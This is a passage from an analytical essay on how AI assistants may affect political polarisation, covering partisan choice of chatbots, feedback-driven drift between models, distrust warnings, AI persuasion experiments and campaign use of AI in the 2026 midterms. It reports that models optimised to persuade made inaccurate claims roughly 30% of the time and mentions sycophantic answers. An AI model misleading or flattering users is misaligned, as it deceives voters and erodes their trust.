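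Trials lasting weeks are already feasible. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week experiment with a representative American sample on how sycophantic AI affects close relationships. A political version could keep measuring participants' opinions for a month after they turned memory off, to see whether any change lasted.

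## Whether supporters of different parties choose different assistants

In the audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, memory moved ChatGPT's answers only slightly towards each user's party, but people could get answers that suit them much better by switching to another assistant. Political sorting across assistants means that supporters of different parties come to use different AI systems, as many Americans already do with cable news channels. Such sorting would weaken the case for convergence, which relies on Democrats and Republicans consulting the same few systems. But it changes what people read only if the systems give different answers, for example if Grok and Claude differ about tariffs.

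### How well party predicts choice

The most direct evidence is an experiment by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues, summarised in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

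The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accuracy. A 20-point gap would arise, for example, if 60% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's chose the same assistant. Paying for accuracy didn't remove the partisan preference, but it may not have caused the wider gap, because participants had also seen more answers by the later task.

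People were also loyal, with 71% returning to a system they had preferred before. Based on figures from Törnberg and colleagues, about 77% of participants shown the systems' real names returned, compared with 65% of those shown neutral labels. Brand names increased loyalty, but most people returned even without seeing them.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found stronger sorting when politics was the main difference between the options. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each searched news sites that shared its leaning and had instructions to reflect that side's principles. The researchers introduced each chatbot by listing some of its sources, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, without calling either liberal or conservative. When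 people could choose, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates took the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one.

With 100 people from each group, those percentages would produce these audiences:

| | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning chatbot | 89 | 75 | 36 |
| Right-leaning chatbot | 11 | 25 | 64 |

The left-leaning chatbot would have a fairly mixed audience, and the right-leaning one would have a mostly conservative audience. Sorting could therefore lead many conservatives to use a separate chatbot, while left-leaning users stay on one that people from both sides use.

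Some evidence of sorting also comes from outside experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers the fact-checking requests on X described earlier, from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. The politics of X's users can't explain both patterns, since both chatbots were available there. However, fact-checks were only 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, and people who ask for one in public may not be typical users.

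The assistants with the clearest partisan followings have few users. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 2,021 American adults in March 2026, 31% said they had used ChatGPT in the past week and 21% Gemini, compared with 5% for Grok, 3% for Claude and 2% for Perplexity. If 8% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats used Grok, and it moved its users 4 points further right than another assistant would, the gap between the parties would grow by 4 × 0.06, or about a quarter of a point. The effect would be much larger if supporters of the two parties divided between ChatGPT and Gemini.

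### Whether the answers differ as much as the brands

If Republicans prefer Grok and Democrats prefer Claude, the text of the answers doesn't seem to be the main reason. A Republican might choose Grok because they like Elon Musk, for example. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues without naming the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the conservative side of an issue gave Grok's ordinary answers an average of 0.60 and Claude's 0.64. People on the liberal side gave Claude's 0.70 and GPT's 0.72. However, the version of Grok tested did not reason before answering, which may have made its answers worse in ways unrelated to politics.

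The reputation of Claude's developer, Anthropic, doesn't obviously explain Claude's appeal to Democrats. In a poll reported by Axios (2026) in May, the company's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties, even after it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

In 2025, Grok's answers were politically closer to its competitors' than its marketing implied. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok's responses to ten polarising statements resembled those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The political scientist Andrew Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that Americans who rated the major models' answers that summer judged Grok's to be the most left-leaning.

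Musk has tried to change this. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised and promised a fix, and the next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which recounts this episode, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Grok had moved clearly to the right on one since an earlier test, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

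Later versions moved further. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports an audit in which Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, though it also leaned left overall. GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. A Republican who switched from ChatGPT to Claude would therefore also have seen a large change, mostly towards answers that gave both sides.

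The differences look much larger when researchers force models to choose. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time, and the two models agreed in less than 10% of races. Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

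Those percentages exclude refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports 313 refusals among GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 among Grok's. Convovo also used the developer interface rather than the ChatGPT and Grok apps, which refused to answer the same question. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, and GPT in 43. The study is therefore better evidence of what someone could build with these models than of what voters see in the apps.

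Assistants with a similar average lean can also differ on particular issues. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, a 2025 study of 31 models, found that the models' overall partisan preferences were small because extreme views in opposite directions on different topics offset each other. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which tested six chatbots before Sweden's election, found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar political profiles, while Grok differed from them on several questions about migration, crime and gender. Two voters who choose different assistants might get similar answers on most subjects but conflicting ones on the subjects that most divide their parties.

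Openly partisan chatbots vary in how partisan they are. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings test. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, whereas nearly every other chatbot rated them equally or declined. A voter influenced by these ratings might come to dislike Democrats more without changing any policy opinion. Arya also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of questions when Brookings repeated them.

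Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored left of centre on both quizzes. Brookings attributes this to the chatbot's reliance on Perplexity. Truth Search users may think they have left the mainstream systems when their answers still come from one.

### Whether people want an assistant that takes their side

Sorting by party should be limited if people prefer neutral answers to ones that favour their party. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer tested this by asking 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the topics. People saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

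Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned their way higher than the other party did, but both parties, and independents, rated answers without a perceived slant highest. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less bias in the answers and rated them as better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models again, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). A company could therefore attract Republicans by making a left-leaning assistant more neutral, without making it conservative.

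One difficulty is that people may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance what each answer would contain. They had GPT-5.4 write answers from each side's perspective, as well as balanced ones with a paragraph for each side. Average approval, on the same scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
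|---|---|---|
| Argues for their own side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues for the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

People in this study liked answers that agreed with them slightly more than balanced ones, which conflicts with the result from Hall and his co-authors. That earlier study mostly compared models' default answers, few of which would have been as one-sided as an answer written to represent one camp. Still, people liked balanced answers much more than answers that gave only the other side, and rated them as almost exactly as fair as answers that took their own side.

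Balanced answers are unpopular on some issues, though the averages don't show this. Balance reduced approval by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Someone who feels that way about a single issue might stop using an assistant because of it, even if they like its other answers.

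Ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Hall suggests in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that people may approve of neutral answers on reflection but still enjoy an assistant that tells them what they want to hear. Most people who say they want balanced news would probably say the same about AI in a survey. The experiment by Heseltine and colleagues measured choices instead of approval, and found partisan differences even with money at stake. Supporters of different parties could all prefer neutrality and still choose different assistants, if they trust different companies to provide it.

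### How user feedback could drive assistants apart

Existing differences between assistants may be small, but sorting could enlarge them. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral", and it has three steps:

1. Supporters of different parties choose different assistants.
2. Each developer trains its assistant on feedback from its own users, which moves the assistant towards their politics.
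3. Users notice the difference, so the next round of choices is more partisan.

The researchers tested the second step with pairs of identical open-weight models. They took 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ and had the models generate several answers to each. Simulated users favoured the answers most popular with their party in Pew surveys. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

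| Model | New questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five training runs. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers more popular with Democrats. The partisan difference could also carry over to new subjects. When Törnberg and colleagues left a whole subject, such as foreign policy, out of training and tested the Qwen copies on it, the copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions on average. This happened less consistently with the other two models.

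The test deliberately used an extreme 90/10 audience split. If the parties were equally large, and 60% of one and 40% of the other chose an assistant, its audience would be split 60/40. Weaker training reduced disagreement to 3.1% of questions for the Qwen copies and 3.8% for the Mistral copies.

Mixing the two audiences' feedback greatly reduced the difference. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the population as a whole:

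| Feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The last figure gives a rough idea of how much disagreement arises by chance, because in that case both copies were learning from the same population.

An assistant with a politically mixed audience gets much of this protection automatically. If ChatGPT's users come from both parties in similar numbers, training on their feedback already combines the preferences of both. The risk is greater for a smaller assistant whose users mostly support one party. Pooling feedback across companies would be harder, since they compete and guard their data. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, but point out that someone would still have to decide whose preferences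 the common standard should represent.

### When the spiral grows and when it fades

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models over 100 rounds to see what happens when the steps repeat. Each user and model has a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users cluster around −0.4 and 0.4, and the models start near the centre. In each round, users tend to choose models close to their own position. Each model then moves slightly towards its users' average feedback, while a force representing the developer's restraint pulls it back towards the centre.

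In the main simulation, small initial differences between models grew and persisted. Models that started slightly to the left usually stayed to the left of the others and attracted a more left-wing audience. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, most of the difference disappeared.

The result depends on how strongly users respond to political fit, which the researchers call α. They estimate it from the choice experiment. Suppose one assistant is 0.3 from a user's position and another is 0.5 away. Half the difference between these distances is d = 0.10. If g is the gap between the parties' choices, then

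g = tanh(αd), so α = atanh(g) / d

The function tanh rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1, because a choice gap can't exceed 100 percentage points, and atanh reverses it. The paid task had a gap of 0.199, so

α = atanh(0.199) / 0.10 = 0.202 / 0.10 ≈ 2.02

If people see only half as much difference between the assistants (d = 0.05), the same gap implies an α of about 4.03, because they respond just as strongly to a smaller difference. The experiment can't show which value is right.

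A simplified version of the simulation shows why this matters. Put all users at exactly −0.4 or 0.4, and give them two models at −z and z, where z is small. With the settings of the main simulation, each round changes z to approximately

z × (0.94 + 0.02α)

The difference between the models grows if α is above 3 and shrinks if it is below 3. At an α of 2.02, the difference shrinks by about 2% a round, and at 4.03 it grows by about 2%. The main simulation used an α of 4, near the top of the estimated range. Törnberg and colleagues likewise find plausible values both above and below the threshold. In borderline cases, habit can make the difference grow, because users who return to the same assistant keep giving it the same kind of feedback.

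The third step of the spiral remains untested. The choice experiment offered existing systems, so it doesn't show that people would notice the differences created by partisan feedback and choose accordingly. Törnberg and colleagues propose testing this by asking people to choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without telling them which is which. It is also unclear how far commercial developers let their own users' feedback shape political answers. A developer might avoid losing users from either party by personalising answers within one assistant, but supporters of different parties would then get different answers without switching.

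### Distrust of the other side's assistant

Even if supporters of both parties use the same assistant, it can't do much to bring them together if one side thinks it favours the other. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to talk people out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, using only truthful arguments. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased made it less persuasive.

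Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger version added facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

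Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the stronger warning, 28% less, and by 0.93 with the milder one. The share of people who abandoned their misconception entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. A general notice that AI can be biased, without saying in which direction, made no detectable difference. The warnings therefore weakened the effect by suggesting that ChatGPT was on the other side, and the same man's record could be used to suggest this to supporters of either party.

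People who saw the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. There was no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans, or between people who strongly disliked the other party and those who didn't. The warning worked even when the misconception went against the person's own party line, so people weren't just defending their party's policies.

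Democrats and Republicans may react differently to an assistant even without an explicit warning. In the survey experiment reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, they reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the fact-checks came from Grok, apparently because of its reputation. Naming Perplexity as the source had no such effect.

He et al. found that people's trust in news headlines moved towards a chatbot's verdict even when its politics differed from theirs. The main exception was true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. For example, when a left-leaning chatbot told conservatives that such a headline was true, their trust in it rose less than when a chatbot closer to their own politics said so. This matters for bridging parties, which requires people to accept accurate information that favours the other side.

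Distrust would weaken an assistant's depolarising effect most if it made people stop using the assistant. Suppose supporters of two parties start at 30 and 70 on an opinion scale, and an assistant moves each group 4 points towards the other. The gap falls from 40 to 32. If the second party's supporters distrust the assistant and move 28% less, the gap falls to about 33. But if they all switch to an assistant that moves them 4 points further from the first party's supporters, the gap stays at 40.

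In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. Political campaigns on the right and the left already encourage such distrust. Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and the left-wing campaign QuitGPT has urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

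## Whether one side can gain an advantage from stronger AI

Campaigns that tell their supporters to distrust AI may still use it to win votes, and one side may use it better than the other. That side's campaigns could have more persuasive AI than their opponents, or its voters could have better assistants. A developer could also shape everyone's assistant to suit its own interests.

Stronger AI on one side doesn't necessarily divide the public. If everyone hears the stronger persuader, the gap between two groups can stay the same, as in the arithmetic at the start. Unequal AI therefore mainly affects who wins, unless the stronger side talks mostly to one group.

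### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study that Burn-Murdoch cited in his simulation, measured how much various improvements add to an AI's persuasiveness. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. For each persuasive conversation, the researchers told one of 19 AI models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, which they had balanced between left and right. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

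On average, the AI moved people 9.4 points. The table shows how much each improvement added:

| Improvement | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
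| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open-weight models identical post-training to isolate the effect of scale, and found that larger models were reliably more persuasive. There was no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, though both are probably much larger than GPT-4o.

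The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. The method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

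The instructions given to the AI mattered about as much. An AI told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation never added more than 1 point, even when the AI knew people's initial opinions and the reasons they gave for them.

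Most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also led it to make more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy often fell. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A campaign that combined the most persuasive methods could expect to move people about 16 points, but around 30% of its AI's claims would be inaccurate.

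AI was also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no such benefit with GPT-4, perhaps because it fit fewer facts into a conversation than the newer models do. If the British result holds in elections, a side with only AI-written adverts is at a disadvantage against one whose AI can hold conversations.

### Private methods and open-weight models

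Post-training could give an advantage to whoever has the best private methods, because competitors can usually buy access to a developer's model but can't see how it was trained. Data on which conversations changed people's minds are also valuable because competitors can't see them. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in this research, withheld most transcripts from a later study partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

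The same methods could also help small organisations. Choosing replies by their predicted effect raised the persuasiveness of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9. The model then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a modest computer can run a model of that size, and no company can stop them from making it argue a particular side.

However, the researchers supplemented this small model with a large one, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's paid service to predict each reply's effect. An organisation copying the method would need OpenAI's permission or a good enough open-weight substitute. It would also need tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after. Paying 56,000 people £12 an hour for ten minutes each would cost about £110,000, which a Senate campaign could afford but a town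 council candidate couldn't.

A lead from a better general model probably wouldn't last long. Using general benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months. That model is Chinese, which might put off an American campaign, but the best American open-weight model was only about six months behind. The difference in persuasiveness could be smaller still, since ten times the computing power makes a model only 1.6 points more persuasive.

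Even a three-month lead could matter if it covered the weeks before an election, because the effects of persuasion fade. The same lead would be worth much less if it ended months before the vote. A lead based on private data could last longer, because rivals still wouldn't have the data after a better open-weight model was released.

### When one side has only human persuaders

A campaign that refuses to use AI would have to rely on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human without being told which. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, they argued about British policy issues and moved opinions by around 13 points on a 100-point scale. Every group of humans did worse:

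| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No human did better than the AI's average.

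The AI's advantage came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a plausible range of less than 2 points either way.

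So a campaign without AI can't catch up just by training its staff, at least where long written answers are welcome. But campaigns often use channels where long answers are unwelcome, such as text messages. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes Convos, a company whose bots introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask the voter a question. An AI writing short texts is more like the restricted AI in the experiment and may be no more persuasive than a well-trained person.

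A side with AI could still talk to far more people than a side relying on human canvassers. The conversations in the policy experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, so one canvasser could hold about four an hour, while an AI can hold thousands at once. The side with AI could therefore gain more from the number of conversations than from the quality of each one, provided enough voters reply.

If every voter talked to an AI from one side and a human debater from the other, and the effects added up, opinion would shift by about 5 points towards the side with AI. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and its lead over humans to 1.5. A lasting shift of 1.5 points could decide a close election, but if only 1% of voters had these conversations, the national shift would be 0.015 points.

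AI could also help a campaign raise money. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p. These were small gifts to a charity, and political donors may respond differently.

### How the parties used AI in the 2026 midterms

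In the 2026 midterms, Republican campaigns used AI in advertising far more than Democratic ones. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 adverts made or altered with AI by early September. Showing them had cost just under $80 million, of which pro-Republican sponsors spent 83% and pro-Democratic sponsors 14%. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reported that the total had passed $137 million by late October, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 elections. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million.

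These totals are weak evidence of a persuasive advantage. They measure the cost of showing the adverts, and a campaign might have spent the same amount showing adverts with actors. Spending on the AI adverts found by early September was also small, equal to roughly 3% of the almost $3 billion that Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports for all political advertising by 9 August. The researchers looked for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they would have missed many subtler uses.

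AI adverts can also give the other side something to attack. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, accused his opponent, Ken Paxton, of making fake AI videos of him, and labelled one of his own adverts as made by humans. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no label disclosing the use of AI.

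A survey of 213 political consultants gives a better picture of work behind the scenes. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), from the American Association of Political Consultants, includes these results:

| | Democratic consultants | Republican consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily, 2025 | 28% | 44% |
| Used AI daily, 2026 | 49% | 64% |
| Used ChatGPT, 2026 | 77% | 67% |
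| Used Claude, 2026 | 45% | 34% |
| Used Grok, 2026 | 5% | 25% |
| Used AI custom-built for campaigns, 2026 | 3% | 14% |

By March 2026, Democratic consultants used AI slightly more than Republican consultants had in spring 2025, so they were less than a year behind. But the gap in daily use barely narrowed, from 16 points in 2025 to 15 in 2026. The data cover fewer than 100 consultants from each party, so the differences for ChatGPT and Claude could be due to chance. The difference for custom-built AI is clearer and may matter more, because campaigns would put their private data and methods into such tools.

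Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists were simulating groups of voters with AI agents, then polling the agents about candidates and testing adverts on them. This could help a campaign choose its message, but most of the evidence that it works comes from people who use it. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini. Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that Democrats also worry more than Republicans about AI's environmental impact and its effect on workers.

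These differences are in how much each party used AI, and none of these sources measures whether Republicans won more votes because they used it more. Democrats had access to the same commercial models, so they could close most of the gap by deciding to use them more, which is quicker than developing new technology.

### Whether cheap AI helps poorly funded campaigns

Bailey and Torres argue in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) that cheap chatbots could reduce the disadvantage of having little money, because personal contact with voters used to require a large staff. An example is Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters as another way to make people feel listened to.

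AI makes conversations cheap, but a campaign still has to find people who will talk. Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages. If those 100 messages cost $3 and a human would cost another $3 in wages per conversation, AI would cut the total cost of a conversation from $6 to little more than $3.

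Now give one campaign $300,000 and its opponent $30,000:

| | Richer campaign | Poorer campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 50,000 conversations | 5,000 conversations |
| AI, with plenty of willing voters | 100,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations |
| AI, with only 10,000 willing voters | 10,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations |

In the second row, both campaigns double their reach, so the gap between them grows from 45,000 conversations to 90,000. The poorer campaign catches up only when the richer one runs out of people to talk to. Cheap AI should therefore narrow the gap most in small contests, such as state legislative races, where even a modest budget can reach everyone willing to chat.

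Firms with more money can also buy better tools. In the AAPC survey, 61% of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. Only 2% at the largest firms relied entirely on free versions, against 18% at the smallest. A firm that holds more conversations can also collect more data on what works, and so improve its persuasive AI faster.

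Data about individual voters may be less of an advantage than campaigns expect. Personalisation added 0.4 points in the British experiments, so knowing a voter's age and interests does little to improve the argument. The data are probably more useful for deciding whom to contact. A campaign that can identify undecided voters and has their phone numbers could persuade more voters with an average chatbot than its rival does with an excellent one.

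### Free and paid assistants

Voters' own assistants can differ in quality too. AI companies often give subscribers stronger models or higher usage limits, so two people who ask ChatGPT about the same ballot measure may get answers of different quality. A weaker assistant might miss a candidate's recent vote, rely on a poor source or explain only one side well.

A stronger model isn't always more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models made more accurate claims when post-training was the same. But in one of the experiments, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Llama model. The share for GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points lower. The researchers had instructed these models to persuade, so the ranking could be different when a voter simply asks a question. Researchers could test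 this directly by asking the free and paid versions of each assistant the same political questions and scoring the answers for accuracy, balance and missing information.

Differences in quality between AI assistants would divide the parties only if a larger share of one party's supporters subscribed to the better ones. Suppose a paid assistant answers 90% of factual questions correctly and a free one 80%. If 10% of each party's supporters subscribe, both parties get correct answers 81% of the time. If 20% of one party and 5% of the other subscribe, the figures are 82% and 80.5%, so a subscription rate four times as high gives the first party an advantage of only 1.5 percentage points. The gap between subscribers and everyone else is 10 points, and it would exist within both parties. How well people use their assistants may also matter.

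### When a developer changes the model

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive and reduced the share of its claims that were accurate by about 12.5 percentage points. The gain in persuasion was bigger than Hackenburg and colleagues got from their best instructions. A campaign can therefore become more or less persuasive because its AI supplier made a decision unrelated to politics.

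If both sides use the same model, an update that helps them equally gives neither an advantage. An update could help one side more if they use different suppliers, and some do. Many more Republican consultants than Democratic ones use Grok, for example. In the British experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.7 points more than Grok 3 did. Campaigns can usually switch to a better model, but internal rules may stop them. Staff at the Democratic National Committee who can use Gemini but not ChatGPT or Claude depend more on Google's changes to Gemini.

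A developer could put one party at a disadvantage by training its model to give that party's campaigns fewer facts, because the number of claims strongly affects persuasion. A campaign could detect this by having the model argue both sides of the same issues with paid participants and comparing how far each side moved opinions. But detecting a 1-point difference would take thousands of participants, and the campaign would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

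## How partisan groups differ in using and understanding AI

A slanted or persuasive assistant can influence a party's supporters only if they use it and believe what it tells them. That depends on whether they have access to an assistant, which version they can use, and how often they use it. It also depends on their skill at getting complete and accurate answers, for instance by asking for the best case against a proposal, and on whether they know how an assistant can mislead, for example by leaning towards what the user already seems to think.

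Partisan groups' use of AI and their understanding of it need to be measured separately. An accountant who uses AI all day for invoices may never have wondered whether its answers on immigration depend on who is asking. Suppose 30% of one party's supporters and 25% of the other's ask an assistant about politics. Among those users, 30% in the first party and 60% in the second don't know that it slants its answers. Then 9% of the first party's supporters and 15% of the second's get slanted answers without knowing it. Based on use alone, the first party would appear more affected.

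### Use at work

The most detailed evidence on AI use by party covers use at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses data from the Gallup Workforce Panel, a large, nationally representative survey that questions the same Americans repeatedly. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI at work daily or a few times a week, up from 13.2% and 9.6% in spring 2024.

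Education accounts for most of the partisan difference in frequent AI use. In the panel, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and graduates use AI more. Across 2024 and 2025, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be frequent users. When Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, the gap fell to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. When they also controlled for other personal characteristics, occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to be frequent users. The gap in early 2026 was also no longer statistically significant once they controlled for education.

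These controls help explain why the parties differ. But if using AI at work affects people's politics, the raw gap of about 5 points is the one that matters for polarisation, because it reflects the jobs and degrees that each party's supporters actually have. The controlled figures are more useful for prediction. They suggest that the gap would shrink if AI spread to jobs that don't require a degree, and they give little sign that Republicans avoid AI on principle.

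Democratic and Republican workers also use AI for somewhat different tasks. Among those who used it, Democrats were more likely to generate ideas with it (50% against 42%), while Republicans were more likely to use it to learn new things (47% against 43%). Democrats were about 7 points more likely to feel prepared to work with AI, and about 9 points more likely to say that their employer had adopted AI tools. The last two figures measure confidence and access, and no study seems to have measured skill by party. That would require giving supporters of both parties the same political question to research with an assistant and scoring what they learned.

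### Political use and trust

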